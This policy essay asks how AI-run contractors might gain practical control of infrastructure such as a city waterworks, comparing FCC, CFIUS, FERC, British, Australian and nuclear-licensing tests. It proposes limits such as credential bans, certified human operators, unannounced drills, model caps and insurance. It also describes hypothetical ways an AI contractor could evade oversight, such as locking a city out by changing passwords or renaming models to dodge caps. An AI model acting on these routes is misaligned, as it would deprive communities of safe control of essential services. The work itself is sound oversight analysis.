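CFIUS therefore considered a lease worth keeping from COSCO. But its power to intervene came from the takeover of a whole company, so the case does not show that signing the lease alone would have transferred control. COSCO had also tried to lease a terminal in Long Beach in the 1990s, and CFIUS found "no credible evidence" at the time that the company could threaten the country, according to gCaptain (2018).

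### Six factors from radio licensing

American law forbids a radio licensee to transfer control of its licence without permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which is why control mattered in Sprint's deal with Ericsson. The FCC uses six factors from *Intermountain Microwave*, a 1963 decision, to decide whether a licensee has given up control in fact.

| Factor | Who has it under the water contract |
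|---|---|
| Unfettered use of the facilities and equipment | The company, because it holds the control credentials |
| Control of daily operations | The company |
| Making and carrying out policy, including official filings | Shared: the city sets tariffs, and the company writes the operating procedures |
| Hiring, supervising and dismissing staff | The company |
| Paying the bills | Shared: the company pays running costs, and the city pays for large investments |
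| Receiving the revenue and profits | Shared: the city gets the customers' money, and the company keeps what it saves from its fee |

The factors have no fixed weights, and actual control matters more than how the contract describes the arrangement. The closest decided case began in 1986, when Ellis Thompson entered a lottery for the licence to run a mobile network in Atlantic City, New Jersey. He won and hired Amcell to build the network and operate it for at least ten years. Thompson lived across the country in Washington State, but he approved the annual budget and major spending and met Amcell's managers every quarter. The FCC concluded that he had kept control.

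The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reasoning in *Telephone and Data Systems, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994). The judges wrote that control of daily operations "must mean more than approval of major expenses" and staying in touch. They also held that Thompson's right to dismiss Amcell for cause did not put him in charge of Amcell's staff. The city's powers over its water company are much like Thompson's, except that the city also sets the prices.

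The court objected that the FCC had replaced a test of actual control with a test of legal control without explaining why, but it did not find that Amcell was in control. Three years earlier, the FCC had ruled against another lottery winner, Brian O'Neill, who also kept formal rights of supervision but had "in effect, walked away from certain critical responsibilities". After the court's decision, the FCC ordered a hearing on Amcell's role. Its reasons included Amcell's broad duties under a long contract and the merger of the network's equipment and staff with Amcell's nearby operations (FCC, 1995). An AI contractor that ran several cities' waterworks from one control room would raise the same concern.

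Better contracts did little to help later contractors. In an auction that ended in early 2015, two new companies, SNR and Northstar, won 43.5% of the licences on offer and claimed about $3.3 billion in discounts for very small businesses. DISH, a large telecommunications company, owned 85% of each, financed about 98% of their bids and managed their operations. The contracts gave the small companies "ultimate control" over staff, but the FCC found that DISH was in control on all six factors.

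The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2017) upheld the FCC's finding that DISH was in control. The judges noted the FCC's view that the small companies' budgets were too small to hire enough people to oversee DISH. Dismissing DISH without cause would have required 12 months' notice and the early repayment of billions of dollars at a higher interest rate. But the court ordered the FCC to give the companies a chance to revise their contracts. They did so, the FCC again found that DISH was in control, and the court agreed in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022).

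DISH's shares and loans make control easier to find in its case than in the water company's, but the reasoning about supervision applies to both. A city with no water engineers and no replacement contractor would find it hard to overrule the water company, even if the contract allowed it.

The FCC itself came to think the six factors too strict for some purposes. In 2003 it dropped them for licensees that lease out their frequencies, because the old test in effect required licensees to run the equipment themselves and so discouraged leasing. Under the replacement, which the FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) sets out, a licensee keeps control if it does the following:

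- It stays responsible for the lessee's compliance and knows enough about the lessee's operations to check it.
- It can inspect those operations and end the lease.
- It deals with the FCC itself on matters about the licence.

A city with a few competent inspectors could probably meet an equivalent standard. Under the same contract, the water company would then be in control by the FCC's 1963 test but not by its 2003 test.

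### Power stations under contract

FERC, the federal energy regulator, lets a company sell electricity at market prices only if the company lacks the power to push those prices up. FERC therefore needs to know which power stations a seller controls, including those it doesn't own. Brattle's *Changes to the FERC's Market Based Rates Requirements* (2007), a consultancy's summary of FERC's Order No. 697, explains that some contracts confer rights "essentially equivalent to ownership". FERC declined to presume that any type of contract confers such rights and judges each contract on all the circumstances, as Brattle had recommended. FERC kept the order's basic decisions when companies asked it to reconsider (FERC, 2008).

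Control depends mainly on a company's ability to affect whether a plant's output reaches the market. FERC has ruled, for instance, that a common type of supply contract, under which the seller must deliver the agreed power or pay damages, does not convey control. The buyer gets electricity but no say over any particular power station.

For the waterworks, the equivalent question is whether the company can hold water back. It has the credentials to do so, but the contract would presumably oblige it to serve every customer. It also could not profit from a shortage, since the city sets the price and pays a fixed fee. The company therefore has control if the test is practical ability, but not if the test is the legal right to withhold. FERC's purpose is to stop companies raising prices, which favours the test of legal right. A rule on AI persons would have a different purpose. A city without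 water is in trouble whether or not anyone profits, so practical ability should count for more.

FERC also has a way to catch changes during a contract. Under a 2005 order, a seller that gains "control" of power stations or lines may have to report a change in its status, according to FERC (2020). A similar duty would suit a 15-year water contract, because the city's engineers may retire and its approvals may become a formality while the contract's terms stay the same.

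### Britain and Australia

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review deals that may threaten national security, and block them if necessary, whatever the buyer's nationality. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest in it, or in relation to it, that lets them use it or direct its use, or do either to a greater extent than before. The water contract easily meets this definition because it gives the company the right to direct how the pumps are used. But the duty to notify the government in advance applies only to stakes in companies, so ministers might have to find out about the contract themselves.

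In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing, even though the university would have remained the owner.

The British definition is so broad that it would also cover a firm that hired a single pump from the city for a week. That does little harm as long as ministers choose which deals to examine. If lawmakers used the same definition for an automatic ban, it could block even ordinary rentals by an AI company, such as hiring a van.

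Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the duty to report an operator does not depend on whether the operator is in control. Those responsible for important assets, including large water utilities, must tell the government who operates the asset and under what arrangement. The city would have to name its contractor because the contractor runs the network. There is no decided case to compare with the others, since a duty to report an operator leaves little to litigate. Reporting does not stop anyone from operating, though the government has separate powers to give operators directions. Unless the law also required the city to report the AI system behind the company, officials would learn nothing about the system from the company's name.

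### The results compared

| Rule used as a model | Would it cover the water company? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on holding title | No | The city keeps title |
| US foreign investment: definition of control | Probably | Whether power over sensitive jobs and information is important enough |
| US foreign investment: leases and concessions | Probably not | The city decides tariffs and large investments |
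| FCC's six factors | Probably | The company runs the network and hires the staff |
| FCC's 2003 standard for leased frequencies | Not if the city supervises competently | The city's knowledge and its rights to inspect and terminate |
| FERC's Order No. 697 | Unclear | Whether a practical ability to hold back water is enough |
| Britain's asset test | Yes | The contract lets the company direct how the pumps are used |
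| Australia's reporting duty | Yes, as operator | The company runs the network |

Small changes to the contract would alter some of these answers, sometimes for reasons unrelated to safety. If the city let the company set tariffs and choose investments, the rule on leases and concessions would probably cover the deal. That rule is meant to identify deals that amount to buying a business, and the power to make commercial decisions is good evidence of that. But the change would not affect how easily the company could stop the pumps.

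Who holds the credentials affects the risk much more. If the city kept its own set, its staff could override the company's commands from a separate control room. The company would then lose its exclusive use of the equipment, and the case for calling it the controller under the FCC's six factors would weaken. The answer under the British and Australian laws would not change, although the city would be considerably safer. Lawmakers who borrowed one of these tests for AI persons would need to add facts such as who can change the chlorine dose and who can lock the other side out.

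### Advice and software updates

Now suppose the city cancels the contract, runs the network with its own staff and hires the same AI system only as an adviser. The staff hold the credentials and accept 990 of its 1,000 recommendations in the first year. All six of the FCC's factors now indicate that the city is in control.

The D.C. Circuit's companion ruling on a Louisiana licence, also called *Telephone and Data Systems, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), quotes the FCC's principle that "influence and control are not the same". Influence amounts to control only if it is strong enough to determine a licensee's policies or dominate its affairs. DISH had that much influence partly because it could limit the pay of the small companies' owners if they ignored its suggestions. The adviser has no such power over the city's staff. If they follow its advice because they cannot judge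 whether it is sound, the adviser has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, without any of the usual signs of control.

The FCC's auction rules set a lower threshold for control. An outside manager has a controlling interest if its authority lets it "determine, or significantly influence" the kinds of service a small business offers. Even this rule is written for companies that manage operations, so a company that only gives advice could argue that the rule doesn't cover it.

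The acceptance rate does not show whether the staff are in charge either, since experts who checked every recommendation from a good adviser might also accept 990. Their response to bad advice would be better evidence. A regulator could test this by giving the staff 50 wrong recommendations in a simulator. The city would clearly still be making its own decisions if they rejected 45, but not if they rejected only five. None of the five tests requires such evidence.

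The power to install software updates can fall outside the tests for other reasons. The maker of the city's pump controllers employs none of the shift staff, receives none of the water revenue and takes no part in daily operations, so it would not be in control under the FCC's factors. The American foreign-investment definition covers unused power, such as the ability to switch off the pumps, but CFIUS cannot review an ordinary purchase of controllers. The British test might apply if the purchase contract gave the maker a right to install updates, though ministers would have to treat a routine maintenance clause as an acquisition of control. Lithuania avoids this problem for power plants by regulating remote access to them directly.

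An update could also change the contractor itself, just as it can change a tool that a utility has already approved. The developer of the model that runs the water company might have no contract with the city. If the developer replaced that model, a regulator who had traced control only to the company would see no change.

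## Limits on operating infrastructure instead of owning it

Lawmakers can make a waterworks safer without settling who "controls" it, by limiting what makes a contractor dangerous. They can restrict its control credentials, require that someone be able to overrule it, shorten its contract, cap its number of clients, or require it to have more money at risk. Regulators already use most of these limits somewhere, usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

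### A ban on holding control credentials

The most direct limit would bar AI legal persons from holding control credentials. An AI contractor could still read the sensors and recommend settings, but someone on the owner's staff would have to send the commands.

Texas has a similar rule for some foreign companies. The Texas Government Code's *Prohibition on Contracts with Certain Foreign-Owned Companies in Connection with Critical Infrastructure* (2021) bars public bodies, including cities, state agencies and ERCOT, from signing contracts that would give these companies "direct or remote access to or control of" systems such as the power grid or a water treatment plant. The rule covers companies that have headquarters in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or that are majority-owned by citizens of those countries. The governor can add other countries. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's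 *Prohibited Access to Critical Infrastructure* (2021) places the same ban on private businesses.

A company can break this rule without owning any infrastructure in Texas. But lawmakers who copied the wording for AI persons would also copy its gaps:

- The client may allow access for "product warranty and support purposes". A company that sold AI-run pump controllers could keep a permanent connection and call it support.
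- The ban applies only if the client "knows" who owns the company, which rewards clients for not asking.
- Foreign shareholders must hold a majority. State Grid's 40% of the Philippine grid operator would fall short.
- The law covers only companies that exist to make a profit, so an AI legal person might escape by registering as a charity.

The Texas definitions also leave "control" undefined. The *State Infrastructure Protection Act*, a model bill for state legislatures reproduced by ALEC Exposed, defines it as the ability to "manage and/or manipulate" infrastructure. That wording would probably cover a manufacturer that can install updates, even if it never does.

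Limits on operators are easier to enforce when something else can replace the asset's output. Grid operators in Lithuania can now cut off solar plants that lack the required safeguards, according to *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026). Other power stations can make up for the lost output. But no regulator would shut a city's only waterworks over passwords the contractor shouldn't have, so the city would need staff who could take those passwords over.

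A ban would also remove some useful functions. Christoph Podewils, head of the lobby group ESMC, told the German broadcaster DW that all inverter makers have "something like a kill switch". These connections normally serve safety or help keep the grid stable. Entergy's software in Louisiana automatically reroutes power around faults, and would lose much of its value if an employee had to approve each change.

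The simplest way around the ban is for an employee to hold the password and enter whatever the AI system recommends.

### Certified people at the controls

A licensing rule can at least ensure that the employee knows the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* bar a company that runs a nuclear plant from letting anyone but a licensed operator work the controls, whoever owns the plant. *Operators' Licenses*, in the same code, requires an operator to be an "individual" and applicants to have a medical examination, so an AI system could not qualify.

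The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* sets out what operators must do to keep their licences. A licence covers one named facility, cannot be transferred, and lasts at most six years, or until the holder leaves the company. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming work. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise for emergencies, partly on simulators. They must rehearse a set of events on a two-year cycle, including the failure of an automatic control system.

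These conditions guard against rubber-stamping better than the waterworks rules do, because reactor operators have to keep doing the job. In some states, a certified water operator can comply from home and may rarely touch a pump.

Even the reactor rules allow software to make some decisions. A plant may vary its output to follow demand if either an automated system or a licensed person can refuse any request that would threaten safety. In an emergency, however, the plant may depart from its licence terms only if a suitably licensed person approves. A waterworks could divide the work the same way, with an AI system making routine adjustments within fixed bounds and a certified person deciding whether to go outside them.

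The cost falls hardest on small systems. Keeping two certified people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees. If each costs $150,000 a year, the total is $1.5 million, or $1.50 per customer for a utility with a million customers and $750 for one with 2,000. Small water systems raised this objection when the federal government wrote its certification rules. EPA refused to exempt them in its *Final guidelines for the Certification and Recertification of the Operators* (1999) because small systems broke the drinking-water rules much more often than large ones, but it let states allow a "circuit rider", one certified operator who serves several systems. The programme that reimbursed small-system operators for certification costs ended in 2012, according to EPA's *About Operator Certification*.

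An AI contractor might try to avoid the requirement by describing its work as maintenance. EPA requires certificates for people who program or maintain a waterworks' remote-control systems only if they also make decisions about how it treats or delivers water. This distinction is sensible, but an inspector would have to find out who really makes the decisions. An annual exam like the one reactor operators take could include a simulator test of how the certified staff respond to bad advice.

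### Short contracts and practice without the contractor

To be able to replace its contractor, an owner needs more people than the certified staff at the desk. It could sign contracts of about five years, keep a step-in right to take over at once after a serious failure, and have its own employees regularly run the system without the contractor.

Time matters because employees leave. If Atlanta's former employees had kept leaving its contractor at the observed rate, 44% would have remained after five years and 19% after ten.

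Britain's telecoms code requires operators to plan for the loss of a supplier, but they may never practise the plan. Reactor operators must practise for at least 56 hours a quarter, which suggests how much practice people need to stay competent. If a city needed 20 trained people to run its control rooms without the contractor, and each practised that much, the total would be 4,480 hours a year, a little more than two full-time jobs. A waterworks is simpler than a reactor, so less practice might be enough. The 20 could spend the rest of their time inspecting the contractor's work, which would also help the city judge the contractor's advice.

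Some drills are too dangerous to run on a working system. The reactor rules let staff practise accidents on a simulator if it closely reproduces their own control room, and a city might have to pay for such a simulator.

Short contracts also cost more. If each handover costs $10 million, that adds $2 million a year to a five-year contract and $0.5 million a year to a 20-year one. A contractor that may leave in five years has less reason to train staff or maintain equipment that will last 20 years.

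Renewal is the easiest way to get around the limit, since a city that renews a five-year contract three times may end up as dependent as one that signed for 20 years. A contractor could also help the owner's staff through a drill, or schedule it for a quiet night. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the date, giving no notice, and having the owner suspend the contractor's credentials for the shift. The drill would then also show whether the staff can work without the contractor's software. If they can't, the owner's step-in right is of little use unless the contract lets the owner keep using that software.

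### A cap on shared operators and models

A reactor operator's licence covers only the facilities it names, which in effect limits how many plants one person can run. A cap on how many facilities an AI contractor can run would apply the same idea to companies, and it would have to apply to AI models as well.

In the earlier example, 1,000 waterworks shared a provider with a 0.1% chance of failing each year, which gave a 3% chance over 30 years that all of them would stop at once. Suppose a law limits each provider to 100 waterworks, so that ten equally reliable providers share the work. The average is still one waterworks outage a year. The chance that at least one provider fails over 30 years rises to 26%, but each failure stops only 100 waterworks, and the other 900 can send crews and spare parts.

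If all ten providers run the same AI model, one flaw could still stop them all. Limiting how many can use the same model would prevent this rare catastrophe but lead to more ordinary outages. For example, if five of the ten had to use a second-best model that fails twice as often, the average would rise from 1 outage a year per provider to 1.5.

Developers could evade such a cap by renaming a model or retraining it slightly. To detect this, a regulator could give the models the same 100 simulated faults and compare their mistakes. If two models each mishandled five faults and their errors were independent, they would usually have no mishandled faults in common. If they had four in common, the regulator should treat them as one model.

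The cap should also count customers instead of systems, because a limit of 100 waterworks treats a village and a capital city alike.

Lawmakers could impose a cap much more easily before one supplier dominates. China supplied 61% of Europe's inverter imports in 2024, DW reports. The European Union's funding restrictions leave more than 200 gigawatts of Chinese-made inverter capacity in place, according to Reuters. Poland's state secretary for energy, Wojciech Wrochna, told Reuters that a confirmed threat should lead to a total ban, but that governments had to weigh the aim against the cost.

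### Compulsory capital or insurance

A contractor cannot pay more in damages than it has. Lawyers call a contractor judgment-proof if it cannot pay a court's award in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. A contractor with $50 million has the same financial reason to avoid a $500 million disaster as a $50 million one, since either would take everything it owns.

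Suppose a waterworks has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cause $500 million of damage, and the contractor can cut that chance to 0.2% by spending $2 million a year on precautions. Average damage would fall from $5 million a year to $1 million, so the precautions would save twice what they cost. The table shows what different contractors would do if they had to pay for any damage they caused.

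| Contractor | Expected yearly payment without care | With care | Saving | Spends $2 million on care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $500 million | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Has $250 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| Has $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $0.4 million | No |
| Has $50 million and full insurance; the insurer can check its care | $5 million premium | $1 million premium | $4 million | Yes |
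| Has $50 million and full insurance; the insurer cannot check | $5 million premium | $5 million premium | None | No |

A law could therefore get the contractor to take care by requiring capital of just over $250 million, half the possible damage. If the contractor were liable only when careless, just over $200 million would be enough, because a careful contractor would not be liable. But a contractor with $250 million would bear only half of the remaining risk, so it might accept a contract that a fully liable company would refuse. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

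*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that governments already require assets or insurance from hazardous waste transporters, construction companies and banks. An asset requirement shuts out contractors that could easily afford the average loss but not the worst one. Insurance lets them in, but it can make them careless. Shavell concludes that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and that either may be better if they cannot.

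The last row of the table shows why. A fully insured contractor whose premium never changes gains nothing by taking care. The effect is worse for a richer company. Without insurance, a company with $300 million would take care because doing so would save it $2.4 million. It would stop if the law made it insure the whole loss with an insurer that could not check whether it was taking care. Most of the laws that Shavell examined avoid part of this problem by letting a company count its own assets toward the required amount and insure only the rest.

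Insurers might not be able to check how much care an AI contractor takes. Shavell (1986) expects insurers to verify equipment more easily than behaviour, so an insurer could confirm that a waterworks has a backup control room but might struggle to tell how the AI system would respond to a rare alarm. In one respect an AI system is easier to check than a human crew, because the insurer can run it through thousands of simulated emergencies before setting the premium. The insurer would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

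Insurance may also be the wrong remedy when care limits the damage from an accident. Shavell's later model assumes that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied care that makes accidents smaller and found that it could be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity completely. Much of a grid operator's work is this second kind of care. ERCOT's power cuts in 2021, for example, were meant to stop a shortage from becoming a total blackout.

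A contractor could evade a capital requirement by meeting it on the day of signing and then transferring the money to another company. To prevent this, the law would have to make the contractor keep the capital in an account it could not empty. Regulators can also hold someone richer liable, such as a parent company or, as in Puerto Rico, a guarantor. Pommey (2026) analyses penalties for a company that hires an agent to prevent accidents and finds that, when the agent might be unable to pay, the best rule can place the penalties entirely on the company. If the client is a city, however, its water customers would pay those penalties.

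President Milei has claimed that AI-run companies would be careful because bankruptcy is like death for them, which amounts to saying that they have more to lose than their assets. In the example, a company with $50 million would take care only if it valued its survival at more than another $200 million. A system that could set up a new company would probably value the old one's survival at much less. The law also can't use prison, which Shavell lists as a remedy for people who have too little money to be deterred.

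Capital and insurance do little to stop a contractor that wants to cause harm, and they cannot restore a city's water. Direct safety rules, including the limits on credentials, staff and drills, work regardless of the contractor's wealth. But Shavell notes that the regulator's knowledge limits how well such rules work, and that a company that follows them pays nothing for the remaining risk. He suggests combining the remedies.

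### When people own the contractor

A rule about AI legal persons would not apply to a company owned entirely by people, even if it ran a waterworks with the same AI system. Such a company is easy to form. As the Texas law shows, a rule based on ownership gives contractors a reason to rearrange their shares.

Lawmakers can avoid this by regulating who may operate the controls. The reactor rules require the person at the controls to have a licence for that plant, whoever owns it. A rule that no AI system may hold certain credentials would bind an AI legal person, an ordinary company and the city's own water department.

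Such a rule would also cover useful software that nobody wants to ban, such as the program that moves the valves in South Bend's sewers. Lawmakers would have to set thresholds based on how much damage a system could do, and allow automation within fixed bounds, as the reactor rules do. Such a rule would be harder to draft than a ban on a class of persons, and utilities would lobby over every threshold. But a ban on a class of persons would do almost nothing, because a contractor could escape it by having human shareholders.

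Some rules could still apply only to AI legal persons. For example, a requirement to find a guarantor makes more sense for an AI person than for an established utility company, because an AI person has no director a court could imprison and may have no parent company to sue.

### Whether the limits would forbid too much trade

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have contract rights because trade would give them a reason to keep the peace, so every contract that the law forbids weakens that reason. Broad definitions make this worse by forbidding more contracts. The Texas law counts any "cybersecurity system" as critical infrastructure and defines cybersecurity as measures that protect a computer or network from unauthorised use. A law for AI persons that copied these definitions might stop one from managing a bookshop's firewall.

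A narrower ban could strengthen the peace, however, because credentials for a power grid also make an attack more rewarding. If they raised the payoff of an attack by a fifth, banning them would make peace more attractive on balance as long as infrastructure contracts made up less than about a sixth of what AI systems could gain from trade. Nobody knows the real figures, but most of the bargains that Salib and Goldstein have in mind, such as research in exchange for computing time, do not involve operating infrastructure.

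Only the credential ban forbids a type of contract outright, and an AI person without credentials could still sell its advice. Under the other limits, an AI contractor could still do the work if it employed certified staff, accepted drills or bought insurance. These conditions would lower its profit and might be too expensive for a small AI contractor, but a small human-run contractor would have the same difficulty.

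### What ownership limits would still do

Ownership limits still matter when operating limits are in place, because an owner can sell a waterworks, pledge it as security for a loan or simply keep it. If an AI owner sold the works or failed to repay the loan, they could pass to a new owner the city never chose. LUMA could do none of this with Puerto Rico's power lines, which it operates but does not own.

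An owner is also harder to remove than a contractor. A city can replace a contractor when the contract ends, but it can replace an owner only by buying the asset or expropriating it, normally with compensation. If the waterworks were worth $1 billion, the city would have to raise that money and find a new operator.

The right to dismiss a contractor means little when nobody else can do the job, as Puerto Rico is finding. A contractor could also keep control of a city's infrastructure for a while by changing the passwords, but the courts would side with the city because the city owns it. If an AI system owned the infrastructure, the courts would instead protect the AI system's right to keep the city out.

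Operating limits work better when the owner is separate from the operator. Someone has to keep a second set of credentials, run the drills and look for a replacement operator, and a city that owns its waterworks has reason to do all three. If one AI system both owned and ran the waterworks, a regulator would have to do these tasks with less access to the plant and fewer people who knew it.

An ownership limit can also worsen the judgment-proof problem. In the example, the contractor with $50 million is careless because it has so little to lose. If it also owned a network worth $450 million, it would have $500 million at stake and would take care, unless the disaster was likely to destroy much of the network's value. Forbidding it to own the network removes that incentive. A country that bars AI persons from owning infrastructure should therefore let them hold other assets that victims could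 claim, such as government bonds, and require insurance for any harm those assets wouldn't cover.
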